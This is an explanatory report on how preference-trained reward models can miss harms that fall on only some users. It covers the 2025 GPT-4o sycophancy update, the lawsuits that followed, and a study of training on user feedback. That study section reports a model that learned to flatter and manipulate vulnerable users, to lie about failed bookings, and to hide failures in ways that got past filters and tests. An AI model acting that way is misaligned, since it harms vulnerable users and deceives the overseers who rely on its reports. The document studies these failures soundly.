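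Chu and colleagues treat the comparison between users as exploratory. GPT-4.1 may have been responding to what these participants wrote, since a detailed description of a problem leaves less to ask about. The researchers did not vary how many questions the chatbot asked, or test whether asking more would have left anyone better off. But unlike the simulations, their comparison shows a chatbot behaving differently with people who were actually depressed, anxious or lonely.

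## Whether a reward model can represent harm that depends on the user

An audit can show that a reply is riskier for one user than for another. An assistant trained on human feedback will learn that difference only if the reward model, which scores its replies during training, can score the same reply differently for different users.

### One score for every user

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into predicted choices. Let r(x, y) be the score of reply y to prompt x. For two replies a and b to the same prompt, let g be the gap between their scores, r(x, a) − r(x, b). The predicted chance that a person prefers a to b is

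P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose a, and a gap of 2.2 predicts 90%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

Let x be the request about the mole, a the reassuring answer, and b the friendly answer that declines to give another verdict. Then r(x, a) and r(x, b) are fixed numbers, so g is the same for every user. A reversal would require g to be positive for an ordinary user and negative for a vulnerable one. A larger model or more data would not make this possible, because r does not take the user as an input.

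However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as text that may include the whole conversation so far. If someone has asked about the mole forty times in one chat, the reward model receives all forty requests and can score another reassurance lower. The problem arises when the difference between users isn't in the text, for example because a user opens a new chat each time or never mentions having OCD.

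Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects people's judgments of responses but that the reward model does not receive. In their example, the developer of a college admissions chatbot asks customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the service for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

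### Why votes can hide a large harm

The same thing happens in the mole example if 10 of every 100 people who compare the two answers are vulnerable and each person votes for the answer that leaves them better off. As before, reassurance is worth +1 to an ordinary user and −15 to a vulnerable one, and the alternative is worth 0 to both, so 90 people choose reassurance and 10 choose the alternative. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes exactly when g = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. It scores reassurance well above the alternative, even though reassuring everyone produces a mean welfare of −0.6.

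If a share *p* of voters is vulnerable, the fitted gap is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which stays positive until *p* reaches 50%. Mean welfare becomes negative once *p* passes 6.25%. Between those two shares, the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that is worse on average.

The size of the harm does not affect the votes. If reassurance harmed vulnerable users by 3 units instead of 15, the mean would be +0.6, but the votes would still split 90 to 10. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that, even with only two responses, two populations can produce identical comparisons when a different response is better on average for each.

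Real people choose less consistently, and their inconsistency can reveal something about how much they care. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own payoffs as scores, ordinary users choose reassurance 73% of the time and vulnerable users almost never do. Reassurance then gets about 66% of the votes, and the fitted gap is 0.65. If the harm were 3 units instead of 15, the gap would be 0.68. The size of the harm now affects the votes slightly, but far too little to change the ranking.

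Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks three or more responses by *Borda count*, which is the average chance that people prefer a response to each of the others. With only two responses, this is a response's share of the votes.

The proof is that, at the best fit, each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average chance of winning. The predicted chance rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. The scores therefore depend on where each person ranks a response, not on its value to them. If a vulnerable user ranks reassurance last, that ranking counts the same whether reassurance harms them by 3 units or 15.

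This makes the ranking depend on which other responses are compared. Suppose the developer adds a curt reply, "Ask a doctor," which is worth −1 to ordinary users and −2 to vulnerable ones. Reassurance beats both other replies among 90% of people, so its Borda count is 0.9. The friendly alternative beats reassurance among only 10% of people but beats the curt reply among everyone, so its Borda count is the average of the two, 0.55.

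Now suppose the developer adds eight more wordings of the curt reply. Reassurance still scores 0.9, but the alternative rises to 0.91 because it wins nine of its ten comparisons unanimously. It now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The alternative is the better choice on average, but it ranks first only because the data contained so many near-copies of a bad answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

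Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Borda count and mean welfare produce the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response. The mole example violates this condition because the user's state changes the value of reassurance but not the value of the alternative. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the mean-welfare ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

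Halpern and colleagues report limits on how much welfare Bradley-Terry training can lose. Suppose each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and let η measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. When η is large, the best response can be worth about η times as much on average as the one the training selects, and possibly more. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a factor below about η/2. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices provide less information about how much they care.

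These results assume that every response can have its own score. A real reward model uses the same parameters to calculate every score, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can even score a response that everyone prefers lower than one that everyone rejects.

The next stage of training can magnify the gap. In an idealized version, it multiplies the odds of reassurance over the alternative by e^(β*g), where β sets how strongly training favors high scores. An assistant initially equally likely to give either answer would reassure 90% of the time with β = 1 and almost 99% with β = 2, so the votes of the vulnerable 10% would have almost no effect on its answer.

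### Missing input, wrong aggregation and wrong label

Suppose the reward model also receives the user's state, *s*, so that its score becomes r(x, y, s). All the ordinary users vote for reassurance and all the vulnerable users vote against it. The model can represent this reversal by scoring reassurance above the alternative for ordinary users and below it for vulnerable users. With unanimous votes, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be infinite, so developers add a penalty that keeps the scores finite. If the assistant gives each user the higher-scoring answer, ordinary users each gain 1 unit, vulnerable users lose nothing, and mean welfare is +0.9.

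This assumes that vulnerable users vote against the answer that harms them. They may vote for the relief it brings instead, in which case everyone chooses reassurance:

| How vulnerable users vote | Model receives user's state? | Answer ranked first | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| For what leaves them better off | No | Reassurance for everyone | −0.6 |
| For what leaves them better off | Yes | Reassurance for ordinary users, the alternative for vulnerable ones | +0.9 |
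| For relief | No | Reassurance for everyone | −0.6 |
| For relief | Yes | Reassurance for everyone | −0.6 |

If vulnerable users vote for responses that bring relief, personalizing a reward model cannot reveal whether those responses harm them. Everyone could vote for reassurance both in a world where it helps vulnerable users and in a world where it makes their disorder worse. A training method would receive the same data in both worlds, so it would have to learn the same scores. Data on which users have OCD would only show that they like reassurance too.

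A reward model can therefore go wrong in three ways. With a *missing input*, the votes reflect the harm, but the model's input does not identify the users who are harmed. With *wrong aggregation*, training depends on how many people prefer a response and not on how much it matters to them. With a *wrong label*, people's choices reflect something other than their welfare, such as relief.

Knowing the user's state solves the aggregation problem only if the behavior affects everyone in that state alike. Suppose a developer can identify anxious users but not which of them have OCD, and 30% of the group is vulnerable. If users vote by their own welfare, reassurance gets 70% of the votes even though it leaves the group with a mean welfare of −3.8.

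Developers often collect these votes from paid *annotators*, who compare answers to prompts that other people wrote. Annotators do not experience the consequences of the answers, and the share of them who have OCD may differ from the share among people who ask about moles. An annotator who has never had OCD may have no reason to think that a kind and accurate answer could harm someone who does.

### Detecting that people disagree

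Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts an average score and a spread, and another divides the possible scores into steps and predicts how likely each step is. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

The test used a dataset released by Anthropic, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input did not include the instruction the annotators had followed, so that instruction was hidden context. In the version of the method that gives each response an average score and a spread, the prompt and response explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness and 77% when it trained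 only on harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% when the model trained on both, which revealed the conflict between the two instructions.

The researchers then used the range of scores to make the model more cautious. They tested it on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. That fell to 13% for a distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. This model was slightly less accurate at identifying the more helpful answer to harmless prompts (66.2% against 68.2%). Without the bottom 1% rule, it chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did, so the improvement came from the rule.

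If vulnerable users voted against reassurance, a similar rule might give everyone the alternative. Mean welfare would rise from −0.6 to 0, but ordinary users would lose the benefit of reassurance because the model would still have no information about which kind of user was asking.

A reward model that predicts an average and a spread for each answer cannot learn the spread from comparisons between only two answers. If 90% of people prefer reassurance, the model can determine only that the gap between the averages is about 1.3 times the combined spread. A small gap with a small spread fits as well as a large gap with a large one. Telling them apart requires comparisons with other answers. If everyone prefers reassurance, there is no disagreement for the model to detect.

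Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how often annotators disagreed in two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 comparisons. They excluded cases in which annotators reported only ties or slight preferences. Annotators still disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Ordinary reward models did not detect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's scores for two responses were closer together when annotators disagreed about them than when they agreed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time, and the researchers' own distributional models were right 58% to 65% of the time.

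Most of the disagreements were about length, format or an unclear request. A wide spread by itself is therefore a poor warning of harm, because it usually reflects differences like a preference for longer answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine such responses themselves, which could help them distinguish disagreements about formatting from disagreements about reassurance.

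### Learning what each user prefers

Personalized reward models are meant to supply the missing information about the user, usually by inferring the user's preferences from earlier choices or messages. Recent tests suggest that this is difficult even when the aim is only to predict what people like.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user whose earlier questions were available. For each question, a language model generated one answer that met the user's particular needs and another that was written to miss them. Human raters scored how well the answers met those needs, giving the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second kind about 1.5. The best reward model chose the answer that met the user's needs 75.9% of the time in its best subject area.

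In the main test, the reward models received no information about the person, so that figure does not measure how well they use it. They probably did better than chance partly because the answers that met a user's needs were also somewhat better in general. Raters gave those answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others.

When Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier questions to the input, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user would want from an answer. A record of forty questions about moles might likewise help little unless it is first summarized as "this user keeps asking for reassurance."

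Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, gave their models choices that each user had actually made. Their method combines two basic scoring functions in different proportions for different people. During training, they look for starting proportions that can be adapted to a new person with a few examples, and they give extra weight to people whose choices are hard to predict.

This method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly on a dataset of 1,287 people with about six conversations each. A single Bradley-Terry model for everyone predicted 64.4% correctly, and most of the other personalized methods did no better than that. The advantage grew to about 2 percentage points on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, which had more examples per person.

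For the tenth of users it served worst, Cai and colleagues' method was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of these low scores may be due to chance, since each person had only about three test conversations. Even so, an average gain of one point is little evidence that the method works for a small group with unusual needs.

A user's choices also show little about how strongly they prefer one answer. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) propose recording how long each choice takes in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They study models that adapt "in context," inferring a new person's preferences from a few examples in the input without further training. They prove that one simplified model of this kind cannot adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, however many it receives. The proof does not cover the more complex models that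 companies use.

The proposal relies on a psychological theory in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. A strong preference leads to a quick decision. If *d* is the difference in value between two answers, and each choice counts as +1 or −1, the theory implies that

d = (average choice) / (2 × average response time)

In the mole example, people who voted according to their own welfare would almost always reject reassurance, whether the harm was 3 units or 15. But under this theory, they would decide about 4.5 times as fast at 15 units as at 3. Response times could therefore be used to estimate the size of the harm, which is hard to tell from the votes.

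In a simulation with GPT-2, a small language model, using response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar kind of user from 69% to 88%. Sun and colleagues also tested the method on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71%. The method could work less well for chatbot answers, since people may take longer to choose between two answers just because one is longer or harder to understand.

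Response times and personal histories cannot correct a wrong label, and they may make its effects worse. A person with OCD who is desperate for relief might choose reassurance quickly every time. A reward model that measured the strength of this preference perfectly would give reassurance an especially high reward for that person. A higher score on a test of personalized preferences would also show only that a model predicts approval better.

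### Labels from clinicians and from later outcomes

The labels could instead come from clinicians, who would judge which reply is better for a particular user. A psychologist who knew that a user had OCD and had already asked for reassurance forty times could choose the reply that doesn't give it, even though the user would prefer the one that does. Training data that included this choice would reflect the harm expected from reassurance.

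The reward model would still need the user's state as an input. If clinicians chose the alternative for the vulnerable 10% and reassurance for everyone else, but the model received only the prompt and the reply, the labels would again split 90 to 10 and the gap would be 2.2. The model could not apply the clinicians' knowledge to the right users. The clinicians would also need to record how serious the harm was, or a severe harm to one person would still count as only one label.

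Clinicians choose the reply they judge safer, without measuring its effect on the user, and they can be wrong. For example, before the trials of emotional debriefing, many might have preferred a reply that encouraged a trauma survivor to talk through the experience.

Measuring how users are doing later would reduce the reliance on expert opinion. A numerical measure could also correct how the reward model aggregates across users. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict each response's value, instead of which response wins, learns the average value. If a developer could measure the payoffs in the mole example, such a model would score reassurance at −0.6 and the alternative at 0, so it would rank the alternative first even without information about the user. Giving the model the user's state would again raise mean welfare to +0.9.

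A 2026 paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, also titled *Position*, makes the case for outcome measures and argues that companies should offer a version of their assistants optimized for long-term well-being. In one example, a user keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. Telling the user once that the person is "probably just busy" may be reasonable, but repeating it for weeks could delay an honest look at the relationship. Someone who judged each answer separately would never notice this effect.

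Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to reward better outcomes. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. A developer could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations using what users report later, such as whether they regret a decision. The two cheaper methods are only as good as the evidence connecting the features or predictions to people's lives.

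The later reports are also difficult to use. Someone might receive 200 answers in a month and then complete one questionnaire, which does not show which answers helped. They may also have changed jobs or started therapy. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that such influences make it hard to attribute a long-term outcome to a particular model behavior, and that the evidence usually arrives after developers have finished training the model.

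A reward model could learn that reassurance is harmful just because people who are already getting worse ask for more of it. A developer could help prevent this by randomly assigning consenting users to either the usual assistant or one that limits repeated reassurance, then comparing their symptoms after several weeks.

Companies might be tempted to use a measure they already collect. Denton and colleagues warn that recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, went through a similar change. Their developers moved from counting clicks to optimizing "long-term value," but often measured it by whether users kept coming back. That measure would count it as a success when a person returns forty times in a day to ask about a mole.

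### Preferences or well-being?

A developer who solved these technical problems would still have to decide what the assistant should aim for. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that it should satisfy each user's own preferences. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training on the average gives everyone direct answers. Personalization would give each group what it wants without disadvantaging the other, and it would let people decide for themselves what counts as a good answer.

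This argument is good for style, where the user is usually the best judge, but weaker when a preference is part of a disorder. Gârbacea recognizes that an assistant may lock people into their current values by satisfying them too well, or use what it knows about someone to manipulate them. The paper therefore proposes "bounded personalization." Assistants would freely adapt their tone, length and format, while accuracy and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. For sensitive topics and vulnerable people, assistants would personalize only with safeguards such as openness and user control.

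Repeated reassurance is hard to place in this scheme. It looks like a matter of tone and mainly affects the user, which would favor adapting to what each user wants. If the developer instead treats it as a safety matter, a single rule for everyone would either deny ordinary users a useful answer or allow harm to vulnerable ones. User control, meant as a safeguard, would let someone with OCD turn the reassurance back on.

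Denton and colleagues and the well-being version of *Position* both reject approval as a sufficient goal. Their proposals could be called paternalistic, because a company would be overruling an adult's request for that adult's own good. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that people and cultures differ about what a good life is. A label such as "better off after a month" depends on an unstated decision about whether calm, independence or freedom from symptoms should count most.

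The objection is serious. An assistant that wrongly decided a user was seeking reassurance compulsively might withhold an answer the user needed, for example about a mole that had changed. The user might be unaware of this judgment and so unable to challenge it. For the assistant to make the judgment, the company would also need sensitive information about the user's mental health, either provided by the user or inferred from their messages.

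Anderson and colleagues reply in *Position* that users should decide for themselves whether to use the well-being version. When it disagreed with users, it would briefly explain why, and they could overrule it or switch it off. They could also pick a role for the assistant, such as a "concierge" that does what they ask or a "coach" that challenges them. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarizing. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer users' choices.

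Much of the objection no longer applies if the user has consented. Patients in exposure and response prevention agree with a therapist to resist their compulsions, knowing that they will want to give in later. A user could make a similar agreement with an assistant by asking it on a calm day not to keep reassuring them about moles. The assistant would then be putting one of the user's own preferences above another, rather than imposing a company's idea of welfare. This also narrows the disagreement with Gârbacea, who argues that personalized systems should learn people's preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to hear more than the views they already hold.

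Such preferences could also provide better training data. A developer could ask people with OCD to compare the two answers when they are not in doubt about a mole, rather than when they want relief. If they then chose the alternative, their votes would contain the missing information about harm, and a reward model given their state could learn the reversal. The developer would still need to check these votes against later symptoms, because they are opinions about what helps.

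Choosing in advance would not help everyone. Some people with OCD do not know they have it and would have no reason to select a different version. Others would select it and then override it at the forty-first request, when the urge to ask was strongest. A delay before the override took effect could make that harder, but a longer delay would give the user less control.

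## What training on users' approval has produced

Users' ratings cost a company almost nothing, so developers have a strong reason to train on them as well as on the choices of paid annotators. OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

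OpenAI admitted in a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025.

### How ratings entered the training

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals that score the model's answers. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

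The April update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

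Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). Shifting 10 percentage points of weight to the thumbs signal cuts that lead to 0.1. A second such shift puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, although either shift alone would have left the frank answer ahead.

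Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part." It did not report training the same update with and without the ratings, which would have isolated their effect. The episode is good evidence that the combined changes made the model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the ratings did.

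Still, the explanation is plausible, because a thumbs-up records only approval. A user who has asked about a mole forty times may give every answer a thumbs-up, even if the answers aren't helping.

### Why the tests did not stop the update

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users.

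OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used ChatGPT. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Testing for user approval was a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained on thumbs-up ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the test would have counted the flattery as an improvement. A much larger A/B test would have had the same problem, because adding participants would have made the measurement of approval more precise without showing whether anyone was better off.

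The only warning came from employees who spent time talking with the model. Some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

### What users saw

OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model, besides flattering users, validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In this report's terms, it validated beliefs and actions as well as feelings.

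*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that Bloomberg reported. A user pretended to have an eating disorder, wrote about welcoming hunger and dizziness, and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated them. According to the article, ChatGPT wrote the affirmations. The tester was not ill, so the test shows only what the model would write, but someone with an eating disorder could have sent the same request.

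OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin," though he thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the second statement, argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the update made this much worse. Allan Brooks's conversations about his formula took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, which supports the view that the problem extended beyond it.

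OpenAI promised to give "long-term user satisfaction" much more weight. This would help when people later regret an answer they liked at first. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and that users would be able to choose among several personalities. Like other kinds of personalization, this choice would do little for someone whose preferred style contributes to their problems.

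OpenAI's second statement offered a more direct remedy. The company committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to blocking a release over a model's behavior even when the A/B results looked good. This would give some weight to evidence other than approval, provided that the tests covered the situations in which agreement does the most harm.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT after withdrawing the April update, then replaced it in August 2025 with a new standard model, GPT-5. Many users protested. Some said they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others said it had helped them through loneliness, grief or illness. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

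The protesters wanted a model they had known for much longer, rather than the April update, which most had used for only a few days. Many of them probably valued qualities other than the model's sycophancy.

Such accounts deserve to be taken seriously. A man who says that talking to GPT-4o every night got him through the months after his wife's death knows how those conversations felt and whether he started eating properly or returned to work. The accounts show that some people valued the model greatly and found its removal painful, which a company should consider before withdrawing a model without notice.

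But he cannot know how he would have done without GPT-4o. Grief often eases with time, and he might have called his sister instead. His distress at losing the model also doesn't show that it was good for him, since people can miss things they depended on as well as things that helped them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants became sadder about ending their conversations even as they liked the chatbot less.

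The protests are also weak evidence of how common the benefits were. People who felt strongly about GPT-4o had more reason to write about it than people who barely noticed its removal. Someone who had become more isolated while using it might also have joined the protests, since the chatbot would have been a main source of company.

OpenAI could have learned more from the removal by choosing at random which consenting users lost GPT-4o first, then comparing their loneliness and symptoms with those of users who still had it. A comparison between paying users, who got the model back, and free users, who did not, would be less reliable because the two groups probably differed in other ways. Either comparison would have to last long enough for the initial upset to fade.

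### The people who say ChatGPT harmed them

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others were suing over it. The plaintiffs include Brooks and the families of people who died by suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes their claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to people's psychological decline.

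In a memorandum that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers blame several features of ChatGPT, alleging that it displayed "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions," remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy and was available around the clock. These allegations concern how OpenAI designed the product for everyone, but the lawyers also argue that the design was foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users.

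OpenAI disputes the claim that ChatGPT caused these harms. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about several years of suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from before he started using it.

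Neither point settles whether ChatGPT made things worse. Advice to seek help may do little if other replies undermine it. Earlier risk factors make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they could also have made him more susceptible to harmful replies. ChatGPT could have helped sustain a crisis it did not start.

Other plaintiffs say the user had no earlier vulnerability. One lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whom his family's lawyers describe as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. According to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, he died after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If this account is right, the harm was not limited to people with a known disorder. But the press release gives only the family's side, and he may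 already have been in distress without a diagnosis.

The lawsuits can produce better evidence than the complaints or the protests. Courts can require both sides to disclose documents, and experts can examine whole conversations alongside medical records. OpenAI's internal tests could show what the company knew about its models' effects on different users. This evidence might establish what probably happened to one person, but it would not show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed people.

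The protesters and the plaintiffs used the same model, but they may have received very different replies in their separate conversations. The widower might have received a patient question about his wife, and a plaintiff might have received a reply that confirmed a delusion. Their testimony therefore cannot establish that the same behavior helped some people and harmed others.

### Where the lawsuits stand

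On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge ordered 12 California cases to be coordinated, including those of Brooks and the Raine family. Coordination lets one court handle the issues the cases share, without deciding whether any of the claims is true.

The number of cases has since grown. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen in July and said plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could continue for years. By December 1, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

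A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of related proceedings in California. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April 2026. The ruling does not establish how ChatGPT affected Soelberg.

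Eight state attorneys general also announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, after a similar one from Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states chiefly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Because these cases are largely about what OpenAI told the public, even a victory for the states might reveal little about which users sycophancy harms.

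### A model trained on simulated ratings

Several months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a developer trained a model only to win users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they worked mainly with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.

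The model replied to many simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the ones users liked and fewer like the ones they disliked. The researchers repeated both steps until the ratings stopped improving.

In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs or commit theft. At first, every user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, it began to do so, and its replies became more extreme as training continued.

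In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Here the cause was missing information, which would affect any user, not just a vulnerable one.

### How 2% of users can change what a model learns

Realistically, not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug abuse, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded appropriate advice. The user descriptions also included clues to the group, portraying gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

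Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two descriptions that differed only in the user's character, to which the trained model responded in opposite ways.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 100 users each rate one reply, and a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1:

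| What the model does | Ratings from 98 ordinary users | Ratings from 2 gameable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone appropriate advice | +98 | −2 | +96 |
| Encourages everyone | −98 | +2 | −96 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | +98 | +2 | +100 |

If the model could not tell the users apart, it would score highest by giving everyone appropriate advice, so the 98 ordinary users would protect the other two. Once the descriptions identify the two gameable users, the model can gain four more points by encouraging them, without losing any with the others.

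In the mole example, a reward model without information about the user favors reassurance because the people whom reassurance harms are a minority. In this experiment, the lack of such information would have helped the vulnerable minority, because they rewarded behavior that harmed them. Information about users lets training follow their ratings more closely, which helps users whose ratings reflect their welfare and harms those whose ratings reflect a harmful wish.

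The researchers also found that the model still treated the groups differently when the descriptions did not say that gameable users were gullible. Any detail that correlates with users' ratings might therefore be enough for the model to treat them differently, including one that a developer would not think to look for.

Encouraging someone to abuse drugs is bad for gameable and ordinary users alike, so the experiment does not show the same behavior helping one user and harming another. A model could safely refuse to encourage anyone. The groups differed in whether they approved of the encouragement. Repeated reassurance may be the opposite case, in which all users approve of the behavior but it harms only some of them.

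### What the safeguards missed

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harmful behavior. They first mixed ordinary safety training into each round, which had little effect on the therapy chatbot even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the problem, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. The therapy model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline replies that passed the filter.

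Filtering stopped the booking chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The user never learned that the tool had failed, and the filter was less likely to detect this deception.

Standard tests detected little of this. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the trained models scored no differently from the original model.

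An average can hide behavior this selective. If a test gave every user equal weight and the model behaved badly with every gameable user, the overall rate of bad behavior would rise by only 2 percentage points. If the test lacked the kinds of clues the model had learned to respond to, the rate might not rise at all.

Safety training made this problem worse. It improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so a developer who saw only the scores might have thought the safeguard was working.

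Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but someone skimming it for bad intentions could have found apparent concern for the user instead.

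### How far the experiment applies

Williams and colleagues found similar problems when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of their Llama model. But all of these models date from 2024, and the researchers chose situations where they expected user ratings to reward bad behavior.

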